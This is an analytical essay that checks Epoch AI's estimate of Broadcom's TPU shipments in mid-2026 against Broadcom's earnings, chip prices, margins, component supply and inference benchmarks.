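In December 2025 Broadcom disclosed that Anthropic was the customer behind a $10 billion order for TPUs and had since ordered $11 billion more. Signs of growth had appeared in the supply chain by August 2025, when SemiAnalysis told clients that it saw very large upward revisions to Broadcom's TPU orders for 2026.

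Epoch AI's method depends heavily on whether these orders were for chips or for complete racks, which are cabinets of chips already connected to processors, cables and power equipment. According to Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*, the first order covered about 400,000 Ironwoods, which Broadcom would sell directly to Anthropic instead of Google renting them out through its cloud. The order's price comes to $25,000 per chip, about twice Epoch AI's median price for an Ironwood, most plausibly because the order was for racks.

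Treating rack revenue as chip revenue would badly inflate a chip count. Dividing $10 billion by a chip price of $12,000 gives 833,000 TPUs, more than double the 400,000 in the order.

By June 2026, however, Broadcom no longer sold racks. When a Deutsche Bank analyst asked about racks and chips on the earnings call, Tan answered, "No rack. It's all chips." Epoch AI can therefore divide Broadcom's XPU revenue for the spring quarter by a chip price without this error.

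The $21 billion total is now a poor guide to how many TPUs Anthropic will receive, because it would buy about 840,000 at the rack price or 1.75 million at the chip price.

Anthropic may also pay a different price from Google for the same chip. If it pays more, a given amount of Broadcom revenue represents fewer chips. Epoch AI says in *AI Chip Sales* that it will adjust for price differences by using the average price across all TPU customers once outside sales begin in 2026.

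### The mix in the quarter before the doubling

Epoch AI's two totals imply an average of about 2.06 H100e per chip in the spring quarter (1 million H100e divided by 485,000 chips). If Broadcom shipped only v6e chips and Ironwoods, we can work out how many of each. Let *x* be Ironwood's share of the chips:

2.33*x* + 0.93(1 − *x*) = 2.06

This gives *x* = 0.81, so about 81% of the chips were Ironwoods. That is roughly 391,000 Ironwoods and 94,000 v6e chips. The Ironwoods provided 91% of the computing power.

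This mix is an illustration based on rounded inputs, not Epoch AI's own figure. Ironwood's share would be 69% if the true totals were 950,000 H100e and 500,000 chips, and 93% if they were 1.05 million H100e and 470,000 chips.

An 81% share would also mean a slower changeover than Epoch AI's general rule suggests. According to Epoch AI's changelog, the v7 started to replace the v6e in the third quarter of 2025, but on these numbers the v6e still made up about a fifth of shipments more than half a year later. This is possibly because Broadcom makes inference and training chips in parallel. The v6e's natural successor would then be the 8i, another inference chip, which only arrived in the summer of 2026.

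Broadcom's revenue is a check on the illustration. At Epoch AI's median prices, 391,000 Ironwoods and 94,000 v6e chips would cost about $5.1 billion, but Broadcom's XPU revenue for the quarter was about $6.5 billion. Other customers' chips would have to make up the remaining $1.4 billion, which seems high given that Meta spent about $1 billion with Broadcom in all of 2024. On the June call, Tan said he expected OpenAI's chip to enter production in late 2026 and shipments to two further customers to begin around the same time.

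The two likely explanations are that TPUs cost more by the spring than Epoch AI's older price table indicates, perhaps because memory prices rose, or that Broadcom shipped more than 485,000 of them. If TPU spending was $6 billion and the mix and prices were as above, Broadcom would have shipped about 570,000. Growth to 800,000 chips would then be 40% instead of 65%, unless the summer count is too low for the same reason.

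## May to August 2026: rebuilding the 800,000 chips and the doubling

Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was $16.7 billion in the fiscal quarter that ended on August 2, up 54% from the previous quarter and 221% from a year earlier, according to results Broadcom (2026) released on September 2. On the earnings call, transcribed in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Hock Tan said XPUs made up 73% of this revenue, or about $12.2 billion.

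XPU sales grew much faster than 54%, because networking products had taken an unusually large share of the spring quarter:

| | February to early May 2026 | May to early August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI semiconductor revenue | $10.8 billion | $16.7 billion | +54% |
| XPU share | just over 60% | 73% | |
| XPU revenue | about $6.5 billion | about $12.2 billion | +88% |
| AI networking revenue | about $4.3 billion | about $4.5 billion | +5% |

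Almost all of the growth in AI revenue came from XPUs. The 88% growth in XPU revenue depends on Tan's remark in June that networking was "almost 40%" of AI revenue. If the share was 38%, XPU revenue grew by 82%. Applying a constant XPU share to both quarters would give growth of only 54%, and far fewer additional chips.

Broadcom probably made most of the summer's chips that summer. By early May it had built up 86 days' worth of inventory, or $4.2 to $4.8 billion, depending on whether Broadcom measures the days against the costs of its chip business or of the whole company. At the start of August it held $4.5 billion. Inventory therefore changed by a few hundred million dollars at most, while the XPUs that Broadcom shipped over the summer cost about $5 billion to make. Some of the TPUs could still have come from the May stock if other products replaced them.

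### What Broadcom shipped

Tan said Broadcom had delivered Ironwoods "in high volume" to Anthropic and Google, and had begun production shipments of the TPU 8i to Google. He did not expect high-volume shipments of the 8i until the following quarter, so the chip was probably a small part of the summer's total.

Broadcom also shipped Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip. This was earlier than Tan had suggested in June, when he expected production to start in late 2026. Production shipments of Meta's next custom chip were due the following quarter.

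Tan said on the call that XPU shipments were more than 3.5 times those of a year earlier, which seems to contradict Epoch AI's count. Toyo Keizai reported the figure as growth in shipment volume. Broadcom's XPU revenue was about $3.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. If about 90% of that paid for TPUs, mostly v6e chips at $4,100 each, Broadcom shipped roughly 740,000 TPUs that quarter. Multiplying by 3.5 would give about 2.6 million chips in the summer of 2026, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate.

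But Tan's "over 3.5 times" almost certainly referred to revenue, since XPU revenue rose from $3.4 billion to $12.2 billion, a factor of 3.6. If Broadcom had sold 2.6 million chips for $12.2 billion, the average price would have been about $4,700, roughly what Epoch AI thinks a single Ironwood costs to produce. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Broadcom shipped about as many TPUs as a year earlier, at around three times the price.

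### From $12.2 billion to 800,000 chips

The reconstruction below uses public figures and is not Epoch AI's own calculation. It prices every TPU at $12,000, Epoch AI's median for an Ironwood:

XPU revenue: $16.7 billion × 73% = $12.2 billion

Cost of the TPUs: 800,000 × $12,000 = $9.6 billion

Left over for other customers' chips: $12.2 billion − $9.6 billion = $2.6 billion

So Broadcom's revenue was large enough to cover 800,000 TPUs. The remaining $2.6 billion is harder to explain. Meta spent about $1 billion with Broadcom in all of 2024, or $250 million a quarter, and production shipments of its next chip hadn't started. Most of the remainder would have had to come from OpenAI, whose chip Broadcom first shipped that quarter, or from Broadcom's smaller customers.

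Ironwood's launch gives a rough idea of how much a new chip brings in at first. Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom shipped 51,000 Ironwoods in July to September 2025, which would cost about $0.6 billion at $12,000 each. If Jalapeño started on a similar scale and the remaining customers spent a total of $0.5 billion, chips other than TPUs brought in only $1.1 billion. TPUs would then account for $11.1 billion. That could mean about 925,000 chips at $12,000 each or 800,000 at an average price of about $13,900, and revenue alone isn't enough to determine which is right.

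The spring quarter has the same puzzle. The mix of Ironwoods and v6e chips that fits Epoch AI's spring totals would cost about $5.1 billion, or 78% of that quarter's XPU revenue. The summer's $9.6 billion is 79% of that quarter's $12.2 billion in XPU revenue. Both shares are close to the 78% that HSBC had forecast for Google in 2026, which appears in Epoch AI's methodology. Taking 78% of $12.2 billion and dividing by $12,000 per chip gives 792,000 chips.

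This close match suggests that Epoch AI used HSBC's share, or something near it, for both quarters, though it could be a coincidence. If so, the count may be too low, because HSBC's forecast was for Google, and Anthropic now buys TPUs from Broadcom too. Unless HSBC counted Anthropic's purchases as Google's, the TPU share should be 78% plus Anthropic's share.

### Is $12,000 still the right price?

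Broadcom's summer results allow a new check on its XPU margin, and therefore on the XPU price. The check compares two quarters in which XPUs made up different shares of the chip business. If XPUs earn a lower margin than Broadcom's other chips, the overall chip margin should fall as the XPU share rises, and the size of the fall shows how much lower the XPU margin is.

The gross margin of Broadcom's whole semiconductor business was about 70% in the spring. In Statementdog's transcript, Amie Thuener, Broadcom's chief financial officer, gives about 76% for the summer, but this must be a slip for 67%. Thuener also gave an operating margin of 61% and operating expenses of 6% of revenue, which add up to 67%. Removing the software business from the company-wide margin of 75% gives the same figure.

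Let *m* be the gross margin on XPUs and *n* the margin on everything else the semiconductor business sells. In billions of dollars, the two quarters give:

Spring: 6.5*m* + 8.5*n* = 0.70 × 15.0

Summer: 12.2*m* + 8.6*n* = 0.67 × 20.8

Solving these gives margins of about 59% on XPUs and about 79% on the other products. If either quarter's overall margin were off by half a percentage point, the XPU margin would still be between about 56% and 62%. That is within Epoch AI's range of 50% to 65%, and the calculation doesn't rely on Tan's or an analyst's opinion of XPU margins.

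The calculation assumes that neither margin changed between the quarters. If rising memory costs cut the XPU margin by two points over the summer, the same equations give an XPU margin of about 61%. The result is also an average for all XPUs, and Broadcom may earn more or less on a TPU than on OpenAI's chip.

The midpoint of Epoch AI's estimate of the production cost of an Ironwood is $5,050. At a 59% margin, the price would be about $12,300, and the range of 56% to 62% gives $11,500 to $13,300. So $12,000 is a reasonable price for an Ironwood as long as Epoch AI's cost estimate is still right. Higher memory prices would raise both the cost and the price.

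The 8i almost certainly costs more than Ironwood. It has 96 GB more high-bandwidth memory, and both chips use HBM3E, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. Epoch AI puts the general cost of such memory at $10–$20 per gigabyte. The extra memory would add about $1,000–$1,900 to the production cost and, at a 60% margin, $2,400–$4,800 to the price. If everything else cost the same as in an Ironwood, an 8i would sell for $14,400–$16,800.

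### How far the count could move

The table shows how many TPUs Broadcom's $12.2 billion of XPU revenue would buy under different assumptions. The lowest and highest prices are the ends of the range UBS expected for a TPU, according to Mint.

| Average TPU price | Other customers spent $1 billion | Other customers spent $2.6 billion | Other customers spent $3.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,500 | 1.07 million | 910,000 | 830,000 |
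| $12,000 | 930,000 | 800,000 | 725,000 |
| $13,500 | 830,000 | 710,000 | 640,000 |
| $15,000 | 750,000 | 640,000 | 580,000 |

The results range from 580,000 to 1.07 million chips, slightly narrower than the 530,000 to 1.2 million that Epoch AI's usual 90% interval would give. Epoch AI's summary of the finding gives no interval for this quarter. The first column is probably closer to the truth than the third, because the other customers seem to have bought little. If their spending was low and a TPU cost somewhat more than $12,000, the result is still roughly 800,000 chips, so Epoch AI's estimate could be about right even if both inputs are off.

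The semiconductor research firm that priced Ironwood at $8,000 is the main outlier. At that price, $9.6 billion would pay for 1.2 million TPUs. But under Epoch AI's estimates of production costs, that price would give Broadcom a gross margin of only 31% to 43%, well below the 56% to 62% that its results suggest. Either the firm's price was too low or Ironwood costs much less to make than Epoch AI thinks.

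A difference between what Google and Anthropic pay would have a smaller effect. If a third of the TPUs went to Anthropic at $15,000 and Google paid $12,000 for the rest, the average price would be $13,000, and $9.6 billion would buy about 740,000 chips.

Sales of complete racks could change the count much more. Anthropic's first order, which Zacks confirms was for Ironwood racks, works out at $25,000 per chip. At this price, each 100,000 Ironwoods sold in racks would bring in $2.5 billion instead of $1.2 billion. Revenue from other TPUs would then be $1.3 billion lower, so the total count would fall by about 108,000. With 200,000 Ironwoods in racks, Broadcom would have shipped about 580,000 TPUs.

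Tan had said in June that Broadcom was selling only chips, and the summer margin of 59% supports this. Broadcom buys many of a rack's parts from other companies and probably earns little profit on them. If it earned none, its $7,200 profit on a $12,000 Ironwood would stay the same in a rack that sells for $25,000 per chip, and the margin would fall from 60% to 29%. With 200,000 chips sold this way and a 60% margin on everything else, the average XPU margin would be about 47%. Rounding can't explain the gap between 47% and 59%, so Broadcom probably didn't sell many racks unless it charges a substantial markup on the other parts.

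### Why the growth rate is more secure than the count

The 65% growth in chips also follows from Broadcom's revenue. If TPUs made up the same share of XPU revenue in both quarters, spending on them grew by 88%. The average price rose by about 15%, from $10,500 for the spring mix of Ironwoods and v6e chips to $12,000 in the summer. Dividing 1.88 by 1.15 gives 1.64, or 64% more chips.

This is not fully independent of Epoch AI's estimate, because the spring mix comes from Epoch AI's own totals. If Broadcom had already stopped making the v6e by the spring, the average price wouldn't have changed and the number of chips would have grown by the full 88%.

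Growth is still about 65% if other customers' chips were only 8% of XPU revenue in both quarters. Broadcom would then have shipped about 570,000 TPUs in the spring and about 940,000 in the summer. Growth falls to 40% if the 8% share is applied only to the spring, which leaves the summer estimate at 800,000.

The error cancels only if other customers' share stayed the same. That share may well have risen, because OpenAI's chip started shipping in the summer. If it went from 8% to 15%, TPU spending grew from $6 billion to $10.4 billion, which pays for about 860,000 chips in the summer. Growth would then be about 52%. So I think 65% is more likely too high than too low, unless the v6e disappeared earlier than Epoch AI's totals imply.

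### Where the doubling came from

Growth in the number of chips accounts for about 72% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale. Rounding could put that share anywhere from 63% to 83%, assuming the number of chips grew by 60% to 70% and computing power by 90% to 110%.

Dividing the doubling by money gives a different picture:

| | February to early May 2026 | May to early August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
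| Spending on TPUs (reconstructed) | $5.1 billion | $9.6 billion | +89% |
| Computing power per $1 million | 197 H100e | 208 H100e | +6% |
| Computing power | 1 million H100e | 2 million H100e | +100% |

Customers got about twice the computing power mainly because they spent nearly twice as much. The newer chips were more powerful but also more expensive, so each dollar bought only slightly more computing power.

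Even the shift to more powerful chips probably came more from Ironwood replacing the v6e than from the 8i. If the v6e made up about a fifth of the spring's chips, replacing it with Ironwood would by itself raise the average from 2.06 to 2.33 H100e. That is almost two-thirds of the rise to 2.5 on a logarithmic scale, so the 8i would have to account for only the rest.

How many 8i chips would that take? If each provides 5.1 H100e and all the others were Ironwoods, the 8i's share *s* follows from:

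5.1*s* + 2.33(1 − *s*) = 2.5

This gives *s* = 0.06, or about 49,000 chips. It would be a mistake to rely on this number, because small changes in the inputs have a large effect:

| Assumption | 8i share | Number of 8i chips |
|---|---|---|
| 800,000 TPUs and 2 million H100e | 6% | 49,000 |
| 850,000 TPUs and 1.95 million H100e | 0% | none |
| 750,000 TPUs and 2.05 million H100e | 15% | 109,000 |
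| 800,000 TPUs and 2 million H100e, with 10% still v6e | 11% | 90,000 |
| 800,000 TPUs and 2 million H100e, with each 8i at 2.55 H100e | 76% | 610,000 |

The last row uses the lower possible speed for the 8i, half of its 4-bit peak. A 76% share is hard to reconcile with Tan's account of the quarter, in which Ironwood was the high-volume chip and the 8i had only begun to ship. This suggests that Epoch AI used a value near 5.1 H100e, but the evidence is weak because the rounded totals also allow for almost no 8i chips, in which case their speed would hardly matter.

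The 8i makes the H100e total more sensitive to the production mix. At $16,000, it would provide about 320 H100e per $1 million, compared with about 200 for Ironwood. If Epoch AI shifted a tenth of the summer's TPU spending from Ironwood to the 8i in its estimate, the chip count would fall by 2.5% but computing power would rise by 6%. By contrast, the changeover from the v6e to Ironwood had a large effect on the number of chips and a small one on computing power.

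### Fiscal or calendar quarter?

In the title of his estimate, Josh You writes only that shipments doubled "from Q2 to Q3 2026". According to Epoch AI's newsletter, these are Broadcom's fiscal quarters, and the revenue figures confirm it.

About two-thirds of the calendar third quarter falls in Broadcom's fiscal fourth quarter, which ended on November 1. Broadcom hadn't reported that quarter when Epoch AI published on November 4, so a calendar figure would have had to rely on Broadcom's forecast of $21.7 billion in AI revenue. Assuming constant sales within each fiscal quarter, and an XPU share that stayed at 73%, the two readings compare as follows:

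| | Earlier quarter | Later quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue, fiscal quarters | $10.8 billion | $16.7 billion | +54% |
| AI revenue, calendar quarters | $14.6 billion | $20.1 billion | +38% |
| XPU revenue, fiscal quarters | $6.5 billion | $12.2 billion | +88% |
| XPU revenue, calendar quarters | $10.1 billion | $14.7 billion | +45% |

Assuming TPUs kept the same share of XPU revenue, Broadcom could have sold 65% more chips for 45% more revenue only if the average TPU price fell by about 12%. But Broadcom was moving from Ironwood to the more expensive 8i, so the price was more likely to rise. The fiscal reading doesn't require the price to fall.

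Epoch AI's past practice supports the same conclusion. In the January data behind *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Epoch AI labeled a calendar quarter "incomplete" if Broadcom's fiscal quarters covered only part of it. As of November 4, Broadcom's reported results covered barely a third of July to September.

The calendar-quarter total would also be higher than 800,000. At the same 78% TPU share and $12,000 price, XPU revenue of $14.7 billion would correspond to about 950,000 TPUs, or somewhat fewer once the 8i's higher price is included.

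## How the estimate compares with other counts and other chips

Broadcom shipped about 1.3 million TPUs between early February and August 2, 2026, according to Epoch AI's figures for the spring and summer quarters. Rallies' *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units* gives a forecast of about 4.3 million for the whole year, which would make the half-year figure only 30% of the annual total. Rallies, a news feed for investors, doesn't name the analyst behind the forecast, so it is unclear exactly what the 4.3 million counts and whether the two figures disagree as much as they seem to.

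### Filling in the rest of 2026

Adding the other months closes much of the gap. The table below uses Epoch AI's figures where they exist. Elsewhere it assumes that TPUs bring in 78% of XPU revenue, as in the reconstruction of the summer quarter, and that each chip brings in $10,500 in January and $12,000 from August. The autumn figure comes from Broadcom's forecast of $21.7 billion in AI revenue, which Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* also reports. The last two months continue at the autumn rate.

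| Period in 2026 | TPUs shipped by Broadcom |
|---|---|
| January | about 150,000 |
| February to early May | about 485,000 |
| May to August 2 | about 800,000 |
| August 3 to November 1 | about 1.03 million |
| November and December | about 680,000 |
| Total | about 3.1 million |

Growth late in the year can't explain the remaining 1.2 million. To reach 4.3 million, Broadcom would have to ship about 2.9 million TPUs in the last five months of 2026, or 1.7 million a quarter. At $12,000 each, they would bring in almost $21 billion a quarter, but Broadcom's forecast implies only about $16 billion from all its XPUs.

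Timing may explain part of the difference. Some analysts track orders for memory and packaging, so they count a chip while it is still in the factory. In the methodology for its AI Chip Components dataset, Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before it is sold. A count of TPUs packaged in 2026 would leave out about 280,000 chips that shipped in the first eight weeks of the year and include at least 630,000 that will ship in early 2027. That would raise the total to about 3.5 million.

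The forecast is also for Google's TPUs, so it may include MediaTek's as well as Broadcom's. Broadcom may also have shipped more than Epoch AI thinks. If Broadcom's other XPU customers bought as little as their known programs suggest, the summer count would be about 925,000, and adjusting every quarter the same way would bring the annual total to about 4 million. The forecast therefore fits a summer count somewhat above 800,000 better than one below it, but it is only weak evidence because it is anonymous.

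By most of these figures, the number of chips would grow only modestly. Epoch AI's January table lists about 2.35 million TPUs from January to November 2, 2025, a rate of 2.8 million a year. Almost 90% of them were the small, cheap v6e.

Better counts exist, but they are mostly available only to paying clients. Counterpoint Research's *AI ASICs Shipment Forecast, Dec 2025* (2025) significantly revises 2026 volumes for custom AI chips, mainly because of TPUs. SemiAnalysis sells a quarterly count of TPU shipments, the closest equivalent to Epoch AI's. Its publicly available *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at more than a million TPUs. Anthropic is buying about 400,000 of these and renting the rest from Google. The piece gives no delivery dates, so this number can't be used to check the estimate for any particular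 quarter.

### Were there enough parts for 800,000 TPUs?

The estimate can also be checked against whether the industry could have supplied the components. Epoch AI's component data run from the first quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, so they cover neither of the quarters in question. Their TPU volumes also come from Epoch AI's own sales database, so Google's share of each component is not an independent check on the sales estimate. The figures for total supply are more useful, because they come from the revenue of TSMC and the memory makers and from reports on packaging capacity.

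*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) identifies high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck in producing AI hardware. If all 800,000 TPUs were Ironwoods, they carried about 154 million GB of it, which would cost $1.5 to $3.1 billion at Epoch AI's price of $10 to $20 per GB. Epoch AI estimates that the whole market for this memory was worth $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, so the summer's TPUs would have needed 14% to 27% of that quarter's supply.

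That is a large share, and Google had not needed one that large before. The 781,000 TPUs of July to September 2025 carried only about 33 million GB, because most were v6e chips with 32 GB each. Roughly the same number of chips a year later needed 4.6 times as much memory. The market also grew by about half during 2025, so 800,000 chips is feasible. At 1.2 million chips, the top of Epoch AI's usual range, the share would be 21% to 41%, which is less plausible but still possible.

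The supply of 3-nanometer wafers was less of an obstacle. Tom's Hardware reports that each Ironwood has two chiplets made on TSMC's 3-nanometer process, so 800,000 Ironwoods contain 1.6 million chiplets. Even if each wafer yielded only 24 good chiplets, Broadcom would have needed 67,000 wafers, about 15% of the world's 3-nanometer output in the last quarter of 2025.

Packaging capacity raises questions about the growth rate more than the count. Epoch AI's sources put TSMC's capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and expect 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. If capacity grew in a straight line between the midpoints of those ranges, as Epoch AI assumes for earlier years, it was only about 10% higher when the summer's TPUs were packaged than when the spring's were, but shipments rose 65%. Google's share of packaging capacity would therefore have had to rise by half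 in one quarter, and by more if an Ironwood takes up more of a wafer than a v6e.

Broadcom may have packaged some of the chips earlier and held them, as the rise in its inventory in the spring also suggests. This seems more likely than TSMC moving capacity between customers that quickly or expanding faster than analysts expected. If Broadcom did hold chips, the 65% partly reflects when it delivered them.

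### Two million H100e beside Google's total and Nvidia's shipments

The TPUs in Epoch AI's January table, which runs from October 2022 to November 2, 2025, add up to about 3.1 million H100e. Broadcom shipped nearly two-thirds as much computing power in the three months between May and August 2026.

Google's own total differs because it includes Nvidia chips and excludes TPUs that other companies own. Epoch AI found that Google held more computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. Its total is commonly cited as about 5 million H100e, which is plausible if Nvidia chips and the TPUs of late 2025 account for the amount above 3.1 million. The 2 million H100e shipped in the summer would then equal 40% of Google's total at the start of 2026, although some of it went to Anthropic.

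For Nvidia, the nearest quarter in the January table is July to September 2025:

| | Chips | Computing power | Average per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, July to September 2025 | 1.03 million | 2.4 million H100e | 2.3 H100e |
| TPUs, July to September 2025 | 0.78 million | 0.8 million H100e | 1.0 H100e |
| TPUs, May to early August 2026 | 0.80 million | 2.0 million H100e | 2.5 H100e |

A year earlier, the average TPU had less than half the computing power of the average Nvidia chip. By the summer of 2026, it matched Nvidia's main Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, which each count as 2.53 H100e.

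Nvidia had also grown in the meantime. The chips in the table for July to September 2025, from five designers, total about 3.9 million H100e. If worldwide additions then grew at Epoch AI's trend of 2.5-fold a year, they reached about 8.4 million H100e in the May-to-August quarter. Broadcom's TPUs would have risen from 20% of the total to 24%. If Nvidia kept its 61% share, it shipped about 5 million H100e, two and a half times Broadcom's TPU total. These are extrapolations, and Nvidia's actual figure could easily be a million higher or lower.

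The gap in spending was wider than the gap in computing power. At the $43,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes, 2 million H100e of B300s would cost about $34 billion. In the previous section's reconstruction, Google and Anthropic paid $9.6 billion for the same amount of computing power in TPUs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Broadcom's revenue doesn't include what Google pays its own engineers to design the chip.

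### Why the doubling is not a growth rate

If the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled every quarter, it would grow 16-fold in a year, to 32 million H100e in the summer quarter of 2027. That is about as much as all the AI chips sold worldwide up to the middle of 2026. The January table has roughly 12.5 million H100e up to June 2025, and Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total grew 2.6-fold over the following twelve months.

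TPU shipments had never doubled in a quarter during the two years before:

| Quarter | TPU computing power | Change |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 183,000 H100e | |
| October to December 2024 | 283,000 H100e | +55% |
| January to March 2025 | 440,000 H100e | +55% |
| April to June 2025 | 627,000 H100e | +43% |
| July to September 2025 | 796,000 H100e | +27% |
| February to early May 2026 | about 1 million H100e | +26% in seven months |
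| May to early August 2026 | about 2 million H100e | +100% |

Growth slowed for more than a year before it jumped. Shipments grew about 11-fold in the 22 months from the first row to the last. That is 3.7-fold a year, or an average doubling time of six to seven months.

That longer rate is better to compare with the worldwide doubling time of nine months. It shows that TPUs grew faster than the industry, but much less than three times as fast. Epoch AI's estimate of worldwide growth was higher in January, when it fitted a trend to sales since 2022 and got 3.3-fold a year, a doubling every seven months, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The newer fit starts in 2024, so it excludes the surge of 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly 6-fold.

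A worldwide total also grows more steadily than one supplier's sales, because companies release new chips at different times. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had not recognized any revenue from Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, by its fiscal quarter ending in July. This suggests that worldwide growth may have slowed between generations. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose sharply in the summer, before Nvidia's next jump, so comparing the two in that quarter alone favors the TPU.

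### What peak speed leaves out

H100e doesn't account for memory, which often limits inference, but this matters little for Ironwood because its memory advantage over the H100 is close to its rating of 2.33 H100e. It has 2.4 times the H100's memory capacity (192 GB versus 80 GB) and 2.2 times its bandwidth (7.37 versus 3.35 TB per second).

We can therefore check whether the doubling still holds when we change the unit. The table below expresses each quantity as the number of H100s that would provide it. It uses the chip mixes that fit Epoch AI's totals, which are 391,000 Ironwoods and 94,000 v6e chips in the spring, and 751,000 Ironwoods and 49,000 TPU 8i chips in the summer.

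| Measured by | February to early May 2026 | May to early August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed | 1.0 million | 2.0 million | +100% |
| Memory capacity | 0.98 million | 1.98 million | +103% |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.91 million | 1.78 million | +96% |

The doubling holds on all three measures, mostly because Ironwood dominated the summer's shipments. It won't keep holding on all three as the 8i takes over. An 8i counts as 5.1 H100e but has only 3.6 times the H100's memory and 2.6 times its bandwidth. For work that depends on bandwidth, counting in H100e therefore overstates the 8i's performance by a factor of about two.

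Ibarra and colleagues write that the 8i, unlike Ironwood, supports 4-bit arithmetic natively. This new information casts doubt on the value of 5.1 H100e per chip and makes the lower value of about 2.55 more plausible. The third-quarter total includes 49,000 of these chips, so using the lower value would reduce it by about 6%.

Epoch AI's second measure, the Inference Performance Index, estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when an AI agent works with a long context, with 262,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) already in memory and about 1,000 new ones per request. The result depends on memory, the links between chips and low-precision arithmetic as well as 8-bit speed. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells with its own processors, scores 8 times as high on the index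 as an H200, an H100 with more memory. Measured in H100e, the GB300 is only about 2.5 times as powerful as the H200.

On this index, Blackwell chips provide 73% of the world's inference capacity but 50% of its peak 8-bit computing power. Ironwood provides about 14% of the inference capacity. Its share of the computing power isn't given, but Broadcom had probably shipped about 1.3 million Ironwoods by the end of June, equal to 3 million H100e out of some 32 million, or 9%. For both chips, the share of inference capacity is about 1.5 times the share of computing power. If the rough 9% figure is right, H100e understates Ironwood relative to older chips by about as much as it understates Blackwell.

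The index is calculated from chip specifications and does not account for the quality of a chip's software. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput.

### Ironwood against Blackwell in a measured test

On September 7, 2026, SemiAnalysis published the first outside measurements of Ironwood's inference speed. Ibarra and colleagues ran the same open model, Qwen3.5 397B, on Ironwood, B200 and B300 chips. Every test used 8-bit numbers, prompts of about 8,000 tokens, answers of about 1,000 tokens, and "aggregated" serving, in which the same chips process the prompt and generate the answer. The team compared throughput and cost at a fixed speed for each user.

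| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e per chip | 2.33 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens per second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens per second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |

Based on their H100e ratings, Ironwood should have 92% of a B200's throughput. At the slower speed it had 105%, about 14% more than expected from those ratings.

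At 100 tokens per second per user the result reverses, and H100e overstated the TPU by roughly 7% to 13%. Ironwood's tokens were still cheaper, but much of the saving came from the lower cost of running the chip. We can estimate that cost difference from the slower speed, where Ironwood delivered 50.4% more tokens per dollar than the B200 with 5% more throughput, so a B200 must cost about 1.43 times as much per hour. Applying that ratio to the prices in the last row gives Ironwood about 86% of a B200's throughput, and the same method gives 82% of a B300's.

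Responses also took longer to begin on Ironwood. With 256 requests running at once, the average delay before the first token was 5.41 seconds, compared with 3.75 on the B200 and 2.40 on the B300.

None of the chips came close to its peak speed. The model uses about 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, at roughly two operations per parameter. Ironwood's 9,364 tokens per second therefore took about 320 trillion operations per second, or 7% of its rated 4,614 trillion. This count leaves out some of the arithmetic, and the peak figure isn't meant to predict this kind of throughput. Still, small differences in software or memory can easily outweigh an 8% difference in H100e.

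The test suited Ironwood in some ways. Google picked the model as the first one to optimize on its new software, and its engineers spent hundreds of hours on the work. Nvidia's chips kept the lead with 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood can't process any faster than 8-bit ones, though with some loss in answer quality. Nvidia also led by about 30% in performance per dollar at medium response times when it could split the reading and writing between separate chips in a GB300 rack. Google also splits the work this way in its own data centers, but its software for outside customers wasn't yet fully optimized for it.

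H100e seems about right for comparing Ironwood with Blackwell in 8-bit inference, but it seems to overrate Ironwood in 4-bit inference. Networking could improve Ironwood's relative performance on the largest models, because an Ironwood pod links up to 9,216 chips directly, while Nvidia's rack links 72. SemiAnalysis hadn't tested this or published any results for the 8i.

Epoch AI keeps the H100e as its unit partly for convenience, because manufacturers publish a peak 8-bit speed for most AI chips, while a chip's real throughput changes with every model and software release. It also warns that an H100e from one kind of chip may be more or less useful than an H100e from another, depending on the job. It considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. That supports using it for the summer's shipments, at least the part that went to Anthropic,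 which uses its TPUs mainly for training.

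## After August 2026: deployment, sales forecasts and MediaTek's share

Broadcom delivered the summer's TPUs to Google and Anthropic but has not said how many each received. The best clue is Hock Tan's statement on the September earnings call, transcribed by Statementdog, that Broadcom was deploying one gigawatt of Ironwood for Anthropic over the whole of 2026. AI companies often measure orders by the electrical power the installed chips will need.

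Google also sells some of its TPUs as complete systems. According to tradingcenter.it, management of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said on the October 28 earnings call that Google first builds up inventory for signed contracts and is paid on delivery. A TPU that Broadcom has shipped may therefore wait in Google's inventory before it reaches the customer who will install it.

### How much power do 800,000 TPUs need?

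Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity. One gigawatt divided by a million chips is 1,000 watts per TPU, including each chip's share of the servers and other equipment. At that rate, 800,000 TPUs need 0.8 gigawatts, a little less than a large nuclear reactor produces. They probably need more, because Anthropic said "up to" a million chips but "over" a gigawatt.

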